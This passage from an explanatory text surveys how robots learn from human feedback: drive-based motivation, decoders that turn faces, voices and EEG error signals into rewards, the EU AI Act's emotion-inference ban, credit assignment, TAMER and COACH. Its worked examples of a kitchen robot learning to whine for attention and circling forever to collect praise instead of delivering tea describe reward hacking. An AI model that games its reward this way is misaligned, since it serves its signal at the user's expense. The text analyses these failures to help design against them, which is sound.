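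A robot could also use its needs to learn language, as a small child does when it learns which sounds get it a drink. Heikkinen, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training*, tested this with a simulated Reachy robot. The robot had levels for thirst, hunger and curiosity, which fell at different speeds. At each turn, the program picked the need furthest below its set point, and the robot said "bada", "paba" or "wada". A person then pressed a key to give it a drink, a cookie or a teddy.

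The robot received a reward of 1 for the object it needed and −1 for either of the others, and used Q-learning to learn which sound to make for each need. The sounds had no meaning at first, so the robot and the person had to settle on their meanings together. The drive determined what the robot asked for, but not the size of the reward. The reward for a drink was 1 whether the robot was slightly or very thirsty, whereas a reward based on drive reduction could have been larger when the need was more urgent.

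The 28 participants learned better when the robot thanked them with a different gesture for each need than when it chose its gestures at random (p = .017). Over the last eight of 25 turns, the average reward was 0.39 with distinct gestures and 0.21 with random ones, which corresponds to 69% and 61% correct choices, compared with 33% for guessing. Both the people and the robot were learning, and the people didn't always enjoy it. In interviews, "confusing" came up 11 times and "fun" 8 times.

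### A mood that depends on someone's face and voice

iCub's comfort depended mainly on whether somebody was there. Churamani, Barros and colleagues (2022), in *Affect-Driven Learning of Robot Behaviour for Collaborative Human-Robot Interactions*, built an internal state that depended on how the person seemed to feel. Their humanoid robot, NICO, played a version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide something and the other accepts or refuses. NICO proposed how to split 100 points, which were worth 20 bonbons. Its first offer was always unfair, at 20 points or fewer. Whenever participants refused, NICO asked them why and made a new offer, up to a limit of 20 refusals.

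While they explained, a decoder estimated their feelings from face and voice every half second. These estimates, a memory of the same person's earlier reactions and a built-in temperament together shaped NICO's "mood". The mood faded more slowly with a patient temperament than with an impatient one. Under the designers' decay function, 61% of the starting value remains after 50 time steps in the patient case and 2% in the impatient one. A second setting made the robot either excitable or subdued.

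NICO was rewarded both for raising the person's share while keeping at least half of the points for itself and for an improvement in its mood. The mood reward resembles drive reduction because it depends on a change in an internal state, but a mood has no set point, so NICO could not have too much approval. Before meeting any participants, it learned to negotiate from 20 video clips and 500 randomly generated emotional states. In this training, the simulated person always refused offers of less than 40% of the points and always accepted offers of 70% or more.

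In the user study, 16 participants met a patient, excitable NICO and 15 met an impatient, subdued one. All 31 also met a version with no temperament.

| | Patient, excitable | Impatient, subdued |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of rounds | 9.35 | 8.33 |
| Participants who accepted an offer | 87% | 80% |
| Average accepted offer | 45 points | 43 points |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Participants rated the patient robot as more persistent (p = .034) and the impatient one as more generous (p = .018) and more altruistic (p = .033), but saw no difference on the other seven personality scales. Testing ten scales in both directions would produce about one such result by chance, so the evidence that people noticed the temperaments is modest. The study also can't show whether the mood reward improved the negotiating, because every version of NICO had a mood.

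Some participants tried to manipulate the robot by smiling more and asking for more points, while others argued with it sternly. Churamani and colleagues report that both approaches worked to some extent.

### Combining a robot's own motivation with teaching

A need for company can lead a robot to approach a person, but it doesn't determine what the robot learns from being with them. Thomaz and Breazeal addressed this problem with Leonardo, a furry robot with an expressive face that learned to operate a toy box with buttons, switches and a lid. Its motivation system, based on Breazeal's earlier work, had two drives. *Novelty* rose after unfamiliar events, and *mastery* measured how reliably the robot could do the tasks it knew.

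The two drives triggered different kinds of learning and did not serve as rewards. When something unfamiliar happened, Leonardo made the event into a new task. When mastery was low, it practised a task it already had, and when novelty was low or mastery was high, it tried something else. A teacher could influence this learning by suggesting an action ("try to press the button") or by naming a result worth remembering. A suggestion made Leonardo more likely to choose an action but did not compel it to. Leonardo looked surprised when it created a task and frowned in concentration when it practised one, so the teacher could follow its progress.

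Nine people with no special training then taught Leonardo. Thomaz and Cakmak's *Social Learning Mechanisms for Robots* compares the results with those from sessions in which the robot explored alone.

| | Alone | With a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Actions before reaching one of the teacher's goals | 11.2 | 3.56 |
| Tasks learned | 10.4 | 7.55 |
| Starting states, out of 5, from which it could later open the box | 0.58 | 1.56 |

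All three differences were significant. Teaching made the robot quicker and more reliable at what the teachers cared about, but the robot learned fewer things overall. None of the teachers concentrated on the hardest goal, making the box play a song.

SGIM-D (Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation by Demonstration) combines curiosity with demonstrations. In *Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation for Robot Learning of Motor Skills*, Nguyen and Oudeyer (2014) tested it on a simulated robot arm with a fishing rod. The arm had to learn to drop the float on any chosen point of the water. It took 25 numbers to specify each movement, and most random movements dropped the float near the same spot.

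The robot set its own targets, preferring areas where its accuracy was changing, which is a form of learning progress. After every 30 movements, a teacher demonstrated a cast. Each demonstration interrupted the robot's own exploration, as in the earlier version that *Bootstrapping Intrinsically Motivated Learning with Human Demonstrations* (2011) describes. The robot imitated the cast a few times with small variations, added the place where the float had landed to its possible targets, and went back to exploring.

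Over 5,000 movements, SGIM-D's average error was half that of random exploration. Curiosity alone and imitation alone had similar errors, both higher than SGIM-D's. Since curiosity alone was already better than random exploration, adding demonstrations to it must have cut the error by less than half. Demonstrations helped more when the researchers made the area of possible targets 100 times as wide in each direction. With curiosity alone, the robot then wasted effort on places the float could never reach, while demonstrations kept SGIM-D's targets close to the reachable water.

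The human teacher, one of the researchers, moved a real arm to control the simulated one. The robot couldn't copy these movements exactly, but it learned slightly more from them than from demonstrations by other simulated robots. The person's casts all had a similar shape, which made it easier for the robot to generalise from one to the next. The fishing took place in simulation. A teacher who knew less about the algorithm might also choose less helpful casts.

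### When the robot needs company and the person needs quiet

People can often tell what a robot needs, but they sometimes misread its behaviour. In an early version of the iCub experiment, the robot turned away from too much attention but was immediately ready to respond again, so people carried on as before. The researchers added the 20-second withdrawal to make the signal clearer. Some participants worried that they had done something wrong when iCub lost interest, so the researchers began telling people beforehand that this was part of its toddler-like personality.

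The 2020 study also tested what happens when people are busy. For the middle four minutes of each session, participants had to solve a number puzzle while iCub could still call for attention. All but two answered at least one of its calls. With the fixed robot, participants interacted much less during the puzzle and significantly more afterwards, which Tanevska and colleagues interpret as making up for having ignored it. Participants' puzzle scores did not suffer on average. But the puzzle was easy, nothing depended on the result, and participants had agreed to look after the robot. Ana hasn't agreed to look after one, and a mistake in her bills would cost her money.

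The adaptive iCub reduces the problem by calling less after it has been alone. But its adjustments only ever make it more tolerant, so if it kept them from day to day, a busy week would leave it quieter even when Ana wanted company again.

A robot that learned from drive reduction could be more troublesome than iCub, which had a fixed way of calling. Suppose Ana ignores a quiet beep while she is adding up figures but reaches over to stop a loud whine. Any contact reduces the robot's need for company, whether or not Ana wanted it, so the robot gets a reward of 0.2 for her touch. It gets no penalty for making her lose her place, so it learns to whine.

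Letting the robot comfort itself is a risky remedy. iCub's program decided when to supply simulated company, but a learning robot that could choose to do this itself could satisfy its need without going near anyone. Lowering the set point helps somewhat, but even the calmer robot in the table would interrupt Ana eight times in two hours while she does her bills. To leave her alone at the right moment, the robot has to detect that she is busy, which it can't do from its own company level.

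## Choosing a human signal and turning it into a reward

The kitchen robot needs evidence from Ana herself to find out whether she is busy or whether she liked what it just did. It can use her face, voice, gaze and movements, and in a laboratory it can also use her brain activity. A decoder then turns this evidence into a numerical reward. Some decoders first estimate the person's feelings, usually as valence (how positive or negative the person seems to feel) and engagement (how involved in the interaction they seem to be), and calculate the reward from those estimates. Others predict the reward directly from the signal.

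### Comparing the signals

An ideal signal would follow every action immediately, have only one meaning and require no effort from the person. The table compares the main candidates, with button presses for reference. The timings for faces come from Cui and colleagues, who filmed people watching a simulated taxi. The entries for voice, gaze and distance are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Signal | How often it occurs | How late it comes | What else it could mean | What it asks of the person |
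|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | Often at first, then rarely | After the person has decided and reached for the button | Little | Attention and effort every time |
| Face | Often while someone is watching the robot | Mostly between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it | A smile can be amused, polite or frustrated, or meant for someone else | Staying in view of a camera |
| Voice and laughter | Only when the person makes a sound | About a second for a gasp or laugh, longer for words | Sarcasm, or a reaction to the radio | Living with an open microphone |
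| Gaze | All the time | Almost at once | Shows what has the person's attention, not whether they like it | Keeping the eyes visible |
| Distance and posture | All the time | Several seconds | Stepping back from the robot, or stepping towards the fridge | Nothing beyond being in view |
| Brain activity | When the person notices an error | A fraction of a second | A reaction to some other surprise | Wearing a cap of electrodes |

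People can react facially before an event because they see it coming. Some reactions also last less than half a second, and software trained on posed expressions can miss them.

Button presses are the clearest signal, but bored or tired trainers give fewer of them, and busy people may give few from the start. Kate Candon, a researcher at Yale, had people play a video game alongside Nao, a small humanoid robot. In Robohub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), she says players gave little feedback because they were concentrating on the game. The robot could remind them to give feedback, but frequent reminders would annoy them and might make them play worse.

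Implicit signals avoid this problem but are harder to interpret. In an earlier online study, Candon could predict fairly well from players' faces, gaze and head direction which behaviour they preferred in a game partner. But some of the biggest reactions were unrelated to the partner. One player looked confused and upset because she had just lost a life for the first time, which a decoder could easily have classified as a complaint about her partner. Candon decided that learning from implicit feedback alone was too hard and now combines it with button presses. The first version of the combined system uses people's actions during a shared task, such as making a pizza, rather than their faces. If someone puts aside an object that the robot has just handed over, it was probably the wrong object at that moment.

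A robot can also use one weak signal to help interpret another. If Ana frowns while looking at a bill, the robot probably isn't the cause. If she says "good job, robot" in a sarcastic tone, the tone matters more than the words.

### How much one smile reveals

Suppose Ana smiles after 30% of the robot's good actions and 10% of its bad ones, and good and bad actions are equally likely. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an action was good if she smiled:

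P(good | smile) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.75

If she didn't smile, the calculation uses the remaining 70% of good actions and 90% of bad ones:

P(good | no smile) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.44

A smile therefore raises the estimate by 25 percentage points, while its absence lowers it by only about 6. Ana smiles after a fifth of the robot's actions, so most of the time the robot remains almost as uncertain as before. If her reactions are independent, a second smile at the same action raises the estimate to 90%. Between four and five occasions without a smile cancel out one smile.

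The designer also shouldn't score a smile as 1 and its absence as 0. With these numbers, good actions would earn 0.3 on average and bad ones 0.1, so even a bad action would earn more than doing nothing. Scoring the absence of a smile as −1 causes the opposite problem. The averages become −0.4 and −0.8, so the robot would do best to avoid Ana.

A better reward uses the probability itself, for example 2P − 1. A smile then gives a reward of 0.5 and no smile gives −0.125. The average reward is 0.0625 for good actions and −0.0625 for bad ones, so the signs are right, but the difference is small compared with the variation between trials. The robot would have to try a good action and a bad one about 30 times each before the difference was twice its standard error.

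The designer also needs to know the 30% and the 10% to do this calculation. If Ana smiled equally often after good and bad actions, her smiles would give no information about whether the robot had acted well.

### Learning what reactions mean

To measure how people react to good and bad actions, researchers need to know which actions those people consider good. Cui and colleagues ensured this by tying participants' pay to an agent's results. In the first stage of their method, EMPATHIC, they recorded participants watching the agent and trained a network to predict the agent's rewards from their faces. In the second stage, they used the network to evaluate behaviour from people's reactions alone.

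The agent was a simulated taxi on an 8-by-8 grid. It gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched three sessions each. They started with $12 in poker chips, and the researchers added or removed chips after each session according to the taxi's score. The researchers programmed the taxi to pursue passengers at some times and roadblocks or parked cars at others, so that participants had reasons to be both pleased and annoyed.

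Before relying on a network, the six authors tried to read the faces themselves. They watched each participant's reactions next to a version of the game that hid what the objects were, then ranked the three kinds of object by reward. On average, they ordered about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The faces did contain useful information, since the best author ordered 78% correctly, but none of the others did significantly better than chance.

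The program OpenFace measured head position and the activity of facial *action units*, which are small muscle movements such as raising an eyebrow. The network used these measurements from a short period starting at each event to estimate the probability of each of the three rewards. It received no information about the game, so the researchers could later try it on a different task.

In the recordings, frowns tended to start about a second and a half after bad events, and nods about as long after good ones. Smiles made up a large share of the reactions but had no strong link to good or bad events, although several earlier systems had treated every smile as approval. Reactions to losing 1 point and losing 5 looked much alike, so a face was better evidence that something bad had happened than of how bad it was.

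Cui and colleagues combined many reactions before drawing a conclusion. There are six ways to match three rewards to three kinds of object, and the program started by treating them all as equally likely. Suppose the taxi hits an object and, judging by the observer's face, the network gives a probability of 0.5 to +6, 0.3 to −1 and 0.2 to −5. The program multiplies the probability of each match by the probability the network gave to the reward that the match assigns to that object, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The chance that this kind of object is worth +6 rises from 0.33 to 0.5. After a second identical reaction to the same kind of object, it rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.66. Combining reactions can therefore lead to a reliable conclusion even if the network often misreads individual ones, as long as its errors don't consistently favour the same wrong answer.

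The researchers tested the network on one session from each participant that they had kept out of the training data. Its rankings were significantly better than guessing (p = .0024), but the researchers could not predict subtler quantities, such as whether each move was the best one available. The network could detect that something good or bad had just happened, but not that the taxi had made a mistake with later consequences. A similar decoder in the kitchen would probably count a joke as a success if Ana laughed, even if she then lost her place in the bills.

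In a second test, the taxi learned from the live reactions of ten new people, changing its driving as the program updated its estimates of the rewards. In nine of the ten sessions it scored better than a taxi driving at random. In seven, the match that the program rated most likely at the end led to the best possible driving. The observers were friends of the researchers, watching at home during the COVID-19 pandemic. They had no money at stake, which Cui and colleagues suspect made the results worse.

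In the final test, a physical robot arm was supposed to put only aluminium cans into a recycling bin. Fourteen of the original participants each watched seven movements from a fixed set of eight, earning $2 when the arm recycled a can and losing $1 when it recycled anything else. People react to the arm picking up an object rather than to each small motion, so the researchers averaged the network's estimate of how positive the face was over the whole movement, and then across observers. The resulting ranking of the eight movements had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking (p = .034), where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect agreement.

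This is good evidence that a decoder can transfer from one task to another, but the arm did not learn from the scores. The observers had also supplied the decoder's training data, so the test involved no new people. The ranking combined the reactions of 14 people who were paying close attention, whereas the kitchen robot has only Ana, who is looking at her bills.

### Predicting key presses from faces

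In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) studied many more people in a less controlled setting. At the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 spent up to 15 minutes teaching an agent to play a version of *Super Mario Bros*. They pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove, and the agent learned with TAMER, a method that models a trainer's feedback. A camera filmed their faces. After the researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the instructions or had other problems, 498 trainers remained. The researchers also discarded the face recordings of 31 people, for reasons such as talking, chewing gum or covering their faces.

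The researchers told some trainers that their facial expressions would help to train the agent, although only the key presses did. Some trainers also saw a leaderboard comparing their agent's score with those of the relatives or friends training in the same room. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict, from two seconds of video around each key press, which key the person had pressed. They always tested it on people who were not in its training data.

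| Condition | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 66% | 50% |
| Told that expressions counted | 70% | 51% |
| Leaderboard | 73% | 50% |
| Both | 78% | 51% |

Both changes made people's faces move more, which probably explains the higher accuracy. But trainers who pull faces because they believe the agent is watching are giving explicit feedback. For implicit feedback, the most relevant figure is the 66% from people who had neither the instruction nor the leaderboard. Even that is too optimistic for a robot at home, because the key press marked exactly which moments to analyse, and the network never had to detect whether the person was reacting to the agent.

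Li and colleagues tested whether the agent could learn from faces only after the visitors' sessions, by replaying the stored sessions in simulation with the network's predictions in place of the key presses. In three of the four conditions, the agent performed only slightly better than with random feedback. With both the instruction and the leaderboard, it reached a score of about 10, compared with about 20 when the simulation used the correct key every time. Li and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn from faces alone but performs modestly. The simulation could not show how trainers would have reacted to an agent that misread their faces and so made different mistakes.

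The scores also declined as training went on. Trainers first taught the agent to run to the right, which finished the level and earned 100 points. They later moved on to tricks such as picking up mushrooms, which earned no points, and to teach these they had to make the agent stop running. Some of the apparent decline may therefore have occurred because the agent was trying to do what its trainer wanted, which the game score did not measure.

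### Error signals from the brain

When people notice a mistake, including one made by a robot, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response called an *error-related potential*. Electrodes on the scalp can detect it in an electroencephalogram (EEG). The response is involuntary, so people don't have to decide to give feedback.

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, turned this response into a reward for a simulated robot arm. Their decoder estimates the probability that a two-second stretch of EEG contains an error response, and the reward is

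brain reward = 1 − P(error response)

If the decoder is 80% sure that the person saw an error, the reward is 0.2. Earlier systems mostly treated the response as a yes-or-no signal, which discards the decoder's uncertainty. The arm also received ordinary rewards for completing its task and penalties for hitting things.

The recordings came from an older experiment in which 12 people had watched a real robot do something unexpected. For most of them, the decoder was between 70% and 90% accurate. The simulated arm had to carry a can to a target without touching a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or a piece of bread. The researchers compared the brain reward with a *sparse* reward, which depended only on success and collisions, and a *dense* reward, which also depended on how closely the arm followed a good path. The table shows the results from the last third of training.

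| Reward | Success rate | Path efficiency (1 = shortest) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0% | 0.60 |
| Sparse plus brain signals | 39% | 0.59 |
| Dense | 54% | 0.74 |

Kim, Shin and Lee describe the brain reward as comparable to the dense reward. The 15-point gap in success rates is considerable, but the rates also varied a lot within each condition. In her thesis on the same experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Suzie Kim reports that the arm learned faster and received more reward when she increased the weight of the brain reward from 0.1 to 0.7.

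The program replayed the old recordings while the arm was learning, so none of the 12 people ever saw the arm move. Recordings made years earlier could carry information about the arm's movements only if the program selected them to match what the arm was doing. The experiment is therefore a useful test of whether an agent can learn from a noisy error detector, and it suggests that it can. But it does not show that the arm learned human preferences. Kim, Shin and Lee attribute the arm's less direct paths to people's preference for keeping clear of obstacles, although nobody had expressed a preference about those paths.

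To use the method at home, Ana would also have to wear an electrode cap and watch the robot, because she can't produce an error response to a mistake she hasn't noticed. Someone who already uses a brain-controlled wheelchair or prosthesis may accept this, but it is a lot to ask of someone doing her bills.

### Can a decoder avoid reading emotions?

Many psychologists doubt that faces reveal emotions reliably enough to be used as a reward signal. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues make the best-known case for this objection in their 2019 review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They argue that angry people often don't scowl, and that people also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. Expressions also vary between cultures and situations, so a machine can't reliably identify anger by detecting a scowl.

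Defenders of a closer link between faces and emotions point to regularities across large numbers of people. Alan Cowen and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide*, used neural networks to analyse six million videos from 144 countries and found that particular expressions tended to appear in similar situations around the world. This is evidence against the view that expressions are arbitrary. But the videos recorded situations, not what people felt, and even if the tendency holds across millions of videos, a robot in Ana's kitchen could still often misread her face.

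Cui and colleagues avoid part of the problem because their decoder learns which facial movements accompany gains and losses, without identifying the person's emotion. If people grimaced whenever the taxi picked up a passenger, the decoder would learn to treat a grimace as a sign of a gain. It only needs the movements to differ between good and bad events, just as Ana's smiles were informative because 30% differs from 10%.

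This convincingly answers the charge that the decoder relies on a false theory of emotion, but not the point about variation. A frown at the taxi usually meant that it had just cost the observer money, whereas a frown in the kitchen may mean that the person is doing arithmetic. It is also unclear whether a decoder trained on students with an average age of 20 would work for someone of 80. Cui and colleagues warn that it may work less well for groups with few members in the training data, and suggest training it further on individual users.

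Their method also needs a training task with a known score. Such a score is easy to define for taxis and recycling, but much harder for companionship, where the outcome that matters may be how the person feels. The designer of a companion robot could ask people for occasional ratings and train the decoder to predict them. The decoder would then come close to estimating an emotion, though it still wouldn't have to name one.

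### The European ban in schools and workplaces

The distinction between predicting outcomes and inferring emotions has legal consequences in the European Union. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 5*, bans selling or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, unless the systems are intended for medical or safety reasons.

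Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers were concerned about the power employers and schools have over people. The Act's preamble also cites scientific doubts similar to those of Barrett and colleagues, namely that emotion recognition systems have limited reliability, lack specificity and don't generalise well.

The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (Pingen, 2025) notes that they are not binding. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the guidelines interpret the two settings broadly, so the ban also covers recruitment and school admissions. However, it applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, not from written text. Detecting a smile is allowed if the system does not use it to infer an emotion. Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions.

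The exceptions are narrow under the guidelines. A therapeutic system must be a certified medical device, and general monitoring for stress or burnout does not count as therapeutic use. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing theft or fraud.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the amended timetable in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* says the changes did not suspend or postpone the existing bans. Outside schools and workplaces, emotion recognition is generally legal but counts as high-risk. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, delayed the main requirements for such high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

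A robot that reads Ana's feelings while she does her household bills would therefore normally be high-risk but legal. If she were working from home for an employer, the ban might apply, because the Dutch data protection authority counts home offices as workplaces. A school in the EU probably could not use a robot like Tega, a tutor that American researchers rewarded according to how positive and engaged preschool children appeared.

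It is less clear whether a school could use a decoder like EMPATHIC's. The guidelines treat attitudes as equivalent to emotions so that companies can't avoid the ban by changing their terminology. A score for how content a pupil looks would be hard to distinguish from a measure of satisfaction, which the Act lists as an emotion. A decoder that used a pupil's face only to predict whether the next answer would be right is more likely to be legal. The Future of Privacy Forum also considers it unclear whether the ban covers systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function, which could include a robot that mainly teaches. A school could avoid these questions by rewarding the robot for correct answers or for ratings that pupils enter on a screen.

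## Working out which action a reaction was about

Suppose Ana smiles and the decoder correctly classifies the smile as a sign that the kitchen robot has pleased her. In the last few seconds, the robot has wished her good evening, dimmed the lamp and turned towards the door. To learn from the smile, the robot has to work out which of these she liked. This problem, which researchers call credit assignment, is hard partly because people take time to react, and partly because an action can be good or bad because of what it leads to later.

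### Sharing out a smile

The usual way to allow for reaction time is to divide the reward among recent actions. Assume that a smile has a 0.2 probability of being about the latest action, 0.7 about the one before it, and 0.1 about the one before that. The latest action gets a small share because Ana has barely had time to notice it. If a smile counts as +1, each action's credit equals its probability. Now suppose the robot fetches a blanket and Ana smiles again.

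| Action, in order | First smile | Second smile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say good evening | 0.1 | – | 0.1 |
| Dim the lamp | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Turn to the door | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Fetch a blanket | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |

This rule of adding up the credits from several reactions comes from *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019). Here it gives the most credit to turning to the door, though Ana may have smiled both times because the robot dimmed the lamp. More evenings would usually correct the mistake. If the robot does different things before and after dimming the lamp, the misplaced credit is spread over many actions, while dimming the lamp continues to receive 0.7. But if the robot always says good evening just before it dims the lamp, the greeting will continue to receive 0.1, even though Ana may not be reacting to it.

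Designers assume a distribution of reaction times and weight each action by the share of the distribution that falls within the time the action lasted. *Deep TAMER* (2017) compared a uniform distribution, which treats every delay from 0.28 to 4 seconds as equally likely, with a gamma distribution, which rises to a single peak and then tails off. If a robot acts once a second, the uniform distribution gives a weight of 0.19 to the latest action and 0.27 to each of the three before it, so it hardly distinguishes between them.

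Neither distribution allows for reactions that come early, as some did when people watched Cui and colleagues' simulated taxi. If Ana winces because the robot is about to knock over a glass, these rules attribute her wince to whatever the robot did before it.

### TAMER: predicting the person's feedback

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, built a complete learning method around human feedback. The name stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. A trainer watches the agent and sends it positive or negative signals. The program divides each signal among the recent actions and uses the shares to train a model of the trainer, which predicts how much feedback each action would get in each situation:

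new prediction = old prediction + α × (credited feedback − old prediction)

The agent then takes the action with the highest prediction. Suppose the robot predicts 0.20 for dimming the lamp and 0.22 for the best alternative, putting on music. Ana's first smile gives dimming the lamp a credit of 0.7, so the error is 0.5. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the prediction for dimming the lamp rises to 0.25, and the robot will dim the lamp next time.

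Some later versions use the probabilities differently. *Designing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human Parameter Exploration* (2019) describes a rule that keeps the full +1 as the target for every recent action and uses the probability only to weight the correction to each prediction. If all the predictions start at zero, the first correction is the same as in the earlier versions. But the prediction for an action that only ever occurs close to praise will eventually reach 1, however small the action's share of the probability, unless criticism lowers it.

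TAMER's formula has no term for the next state, which is the main difference from Q-learning, so the agent doesn't work out where an action leads. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) explains that the method relies on the trainer having already considered an action's long-term effects. If Ana says "no" to a joke because she knows it will make her lose her place in the bills, her answer already accounts for that consequence.

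This makes learning fast. Knox and Stone's agent learned to clear more than 50 lines of Tetris on average by its third game, about ten times faster than the best agents that learned without a trainer. *Deep TAMER* applied the method to the Atari game Bowling. Its agents, trained by nine people, outscored the trainers after 7 minutes of training and an expert player after 15. Two standard methods that used the game score instead did not learn a successful policy even after 50 to 100 million training steps.

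The method also requires a lot of work from the trainer, who has to react to the intermediate steps as well as the result. If Ana smiles only when a cup of tea arrives, TAMER learns to hand over tea but not to fill the kettle. Q-learning would pass some of the value of the smile back to the earlier steps.

### A robot that never delivers the tea

A designer could combine the two by treating Ana's feedback as an ordinary reward and having the robot maximise its long-run total. But suppose the robot brings the tea in three steps and Ana says "good" at each one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and then the task ends. If it circles the kitchen for ever through steps she approves of, it earns

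1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

The robot therefore does best by never delivering the tea. Mild criticism doesn't solve the problem. If each step forward earns +1 and each step back −0.5, pacing back and forth forever earns (1 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.81) = 2.89, which is more than 2.71. A TAMER agent avoids this loop because it compares actions only by the next piece of feedback, and +1 is better than −0.5.

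In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone call these loops "positive circuits" and attribute them to people's tendency to praise more than they criticise. For tasks that end at a goal, they recommend discounting future feedback heavily, as TAMER does. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2015), they tested another solution, making the task continuous. If the robot starts on another cup as soon as it has delivered the first, finishing no longer cuts off the praise. Delivering tea and circling then both earn 10, and if Ana gives +2 for the delivery itself, delivering earns about 13. With this change, agents that planned ahead could learn successfully from human reward.

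Another option is to add a reward for the task. Broekens, in *Robot Learning from Feedback*, gives the simplest formula:

reward = task reward + human reward

Broekens tried this in 2007 with a simulated robot that treated an observer's positive expressions as reward and negative ones as punishment. The robot learned its task significantly faster than one with the task reward alone. But adding the two rewards removes the loop only if the task reward is large enough. When the robot reaches Ana with the tea, the praise it could still collect by circling is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the task reward for delivering the tea has to be more than 9.

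The same problem could affect the brain reward that Kim, Shin and Lee added to a simulated arm's task reward. The brain reward is never negative, so an arm that received it at every step could collect more reward by taking longer, unless the bonus for finishing outweighed the extra reward.

Broekens also describes two alternatives, in which the program either uses the feedback as a target for the value of a situation or adds it to the value the robot has learned. In both, "good" is a judgement about where the behaviour is leading, so they are closer to TAMER. Broekens considered it unclear which method was best.

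### How people train a learner

The preference for praise is easy to see in a game that Andrea Thomaz built at MIT under Cynthia Breazeal's supervision. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) describes how 18 people taught Sophie, a simulated cook, to bake a cake. Sophie learned by Q-learning, and the players used a mouse to send rewards between −1 and +1. They could attach a reward to an object, such as the bowl, to show what it was about. The instructions described all rewards, attached or not, as feedback.

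On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Most players gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of the session, long before Sophie was behaving correctly, so her performance does not explain the imbalance. Thomaz suggests that players were treating her as a social being who needed encouragement.

Players also rewarded actions Sophie had not taken yet. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf. Leaving an empty bowl there isn't a step in baking a cake, so the reward only makes sense as a hint to pick it up. TAMER would misdirect such a hint because it shares credit among past actions. If Sophie has just walked to the shelf, the 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 go to the walk and the two actions before it, and picking up the bowl gets nothing.

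In a later version, Thomaz gave players a separate mouse button for hints, and Sophie learned significantly better. In another version, Sophie looked at the objects she might use before she acted. Players then gave fewer hints when she had few options and more when she had many. Thomaz also had Sophie respond to criticism by reversing her last action where possible, which made learning more efficient.

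Players gave 0.77 rewards per action on average, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of the session, whereas the trainers in Akalin and Loutfi's survey had lost interest. Many said they gave more feedback once they saw that it helped. Players also noticed that attaching a reward to an object made no difference, and many stopped doing it. People therefore adapt their feedback to the learner, but TAMER's model treats the feedback for an action as fixed.

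MacGlashan and colleagues studied this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They found that whether people praised or criticised an action depended partly on how the learner was currently behaving. Their method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), therefore interprets feedback as a comment on the current policy. It treats the feedback as an estimate of the action's *advantage*:

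advantage = value of this action − average value of what the robot usually does here

Praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely, in proportion to the strength of the feedback.

Suppose on an evening when Ana would welcome help, a joke is worth 0 to her, quiet is worth 1 and help is worth 1.7. At first the robot nearly always jokes, so she gives it about +1 when it stays quiet. Once it is nearly always quiet, she stops giving feedback for quiet and gives about +0.7 when it offers help. TAMER now predicts 1 for staying quiet and 0.7 for helping, so the robot stays quiet. COACH makes helping more likely each time she gives that feedback, because +0.7 means helping was better than usual. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a physical robot several behaviours.

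### Praise as a message

If Ana's "good" is a comment on what the robot did, treating it as a reward to collect may be a mistake. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, argue that people use praise and blame mainly to tell a learner what is right, not to give it an incentive. On this view, an owner who gives a dog a biscuit for walking towards the house expects the dog to conclude that it should keep going that way. A dog that only wanted biscuits would go back and walk the same stretch again to get another.

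The researchers tested this online with virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. Participants had to teach a dog to follow a path to the house without entering the garden. They gave feedback on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (treats). If they meant their feedback as an incentive, they should have avoided giving a net positive reward for loops that return the dog to where it started.

| Experiment | People | What the dogs did | Result |
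|---|---|---|---|
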